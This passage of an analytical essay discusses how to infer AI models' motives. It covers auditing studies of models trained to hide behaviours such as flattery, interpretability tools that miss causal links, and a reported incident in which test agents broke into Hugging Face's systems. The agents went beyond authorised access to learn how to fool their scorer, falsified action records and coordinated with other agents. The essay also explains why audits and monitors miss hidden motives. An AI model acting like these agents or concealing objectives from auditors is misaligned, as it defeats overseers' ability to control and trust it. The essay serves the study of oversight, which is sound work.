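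*Position* (2026), a paper about making language models more consistent, suggests checking a model's account of its motives against its behaviour. If certain facts are decisive in the model's stated reasoning, we change those facts and see whether it acts as the reasoning implies. The account can be useful for making predictions even if the model has no special insight into itself. Similarly, if a shopkeeper says he charges fair prices because cheating is wrong, we can predict that he will charge the traveller a fair price too.

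### Looking inside the model

If motives are inner states, it seems natural to look for them inside the network. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective connected with reward hacking and to conceal it. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams identified the objective.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to language models through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and then made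 ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

Using ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. This tool used a second model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, which often led the suspect model to reveal what it had learned. It did not look inside the suspect model. Tools that read or altered the network's inner workings helped somewhat with the easiest kind of model, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and none beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

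A confession is not always good evidence either. One tool altered the network to make the model more honest, but it reduced overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

These success rates could understate or overstate how well a real audit would work. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But Haiku had ten guesses, and it started with the information that every model had something hidden to find. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether there is anything to find and has to worry about false alarms.

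Even a correct report that a model flatters people does not establish the model's motive, and the researchers who trained the model may not know the motive either.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a network's inner states, using behaviour that nobody had planted in the network. None helped another model predict how a change in the prompt would affect the behaviour. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool describes inner states in plain language, and its descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour.

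This is a serious difficulty for anyone looking for motives, because attributing a motive means claiming that it causes the action. Suppose we could read the shopkeeper's mind and found him thinking about his reputation while he counted out the child's change. An honest man might think about his reputation too, so we would need to know whether the shopkeeper would still give the right change without that thought. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools alter anything, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were meant to predict. An investigator who can suppress an inner state and watch what the model does has a much better chance of finding a motive, but she is again testing behavior under changed circumstances, this time by making the change inside the network.

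### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigates what the agents were trying to achieve. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

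The agents had been given hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to complete in the permitted way. METR judged that when the agents went to Hugging Face, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that would score them so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess.

This reading rests partly on the agents' written reasoning. AI analysts working for METR labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. They found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. When they had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%.

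The agents' situation gives further support. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached improperly. They therefore had no need to steal the answers, while information about the scorer might have helped them get their answers accepted. Though nobody designed it as an experiment, the situation separates the aim of getting the answers from the aim of learning about the scorer, just as a wrong test separates a wish for working programs from a wish for a high score.

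There are also some grounds for trusting the written reasoning here. The agents probably needed to reason to do such long and difficult work. Many of them wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not look at it.

METR is fairly cautious about its conclusion. Its staff had no time to check the labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They relied on AI analysts that made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled its staff. Agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the records, though all the cases METR found were small tests. METR also could not query the model behind the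 other 95% of the agents, so it could not test how that model behaved in different circumstances.

We should therefore be fairly confident that many agents wanted to learn about the scorer, and much less confident about the 60% and 30% figures. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting.

This reading of the agents' motive does little to excuse them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They chose the break-in as a means, so Knobe's puzzle about whether a side effect was intentional does not arise. A student who breaks into a school office to study the marking scheme has done much the same wrong as one who breaks in to get the answers.

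The motive matters more for deciding what to do next. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by keeping answers out of their reach. On METR's reading, this would have done little good, and it would be more useful to remove impossible exercises and protect information about scoring. We should also expect similar agents to be interested in any system they think holds such information, whether or not it contains answers. The agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI was not checking how they reached their answers, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

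However, learning about the scorer and stealing answers are both *means*, so METR's finding is mostly about what the agents intended to do. The agents could have had the same motive for both, a wish to pass. A system that seeks reward could have joined the attack for this reason, and so could a system with a patchwork of drives that includes passing tests.

Some agents seem to have wanted to help the other agents as well as pass their own exercises. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercises but would give the others information about the scorer, and they wrote about helping their "peers". An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this if it still had a good chance of passing. But many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. Another agent dropped an experiment because it might have harmed its own result.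 The best test would be to observe an agent that was likely to pass and could help the group only by failing.

Nobody has reported such a test. The Decoder, a technology news site, says METR wants full investigations into whether agents would have done worse things under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects these could take weeks or months.

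### When developers train on the measure

A model's behaviour in changed circumstances, its written reasoning and its inner states are all proxies for its motive, as the town council's complaint count is a proxy for fair treatment. They can fail in the same way if developers train on them. Rewarding a model for reasoning that shows no sign of a bad motive favours models with good motives, but it equally favours models with bad motives that do not show up in their reasoning. The developers could check for hidden motives by reading the model's inner states. If they then train on those readings too, they favour models whose bad motives escape both checks, and they need a third check.

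Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved the faithfulness of written reasoning by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints, but by only 2 points in a more general setting.

A developer can stop the regress for a while by keeping one measure out of training and using it only to check the finished model. But if she trains a new version whenever one fails, she selects for passing the check even though she never rewards it in training. Suppose that every version has the same hidden motive, and that her audit catches it 58% of the time, the best average rate in AuditBench. Each version then has a 42% chance of passing, and if the audits are independent, there is a 93% chance that one of the first five will pass. The earlier failures suggest that her training tends to produce the motive, so anyone deciding whether to trust the version that passed needs to know how many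 failed before it.
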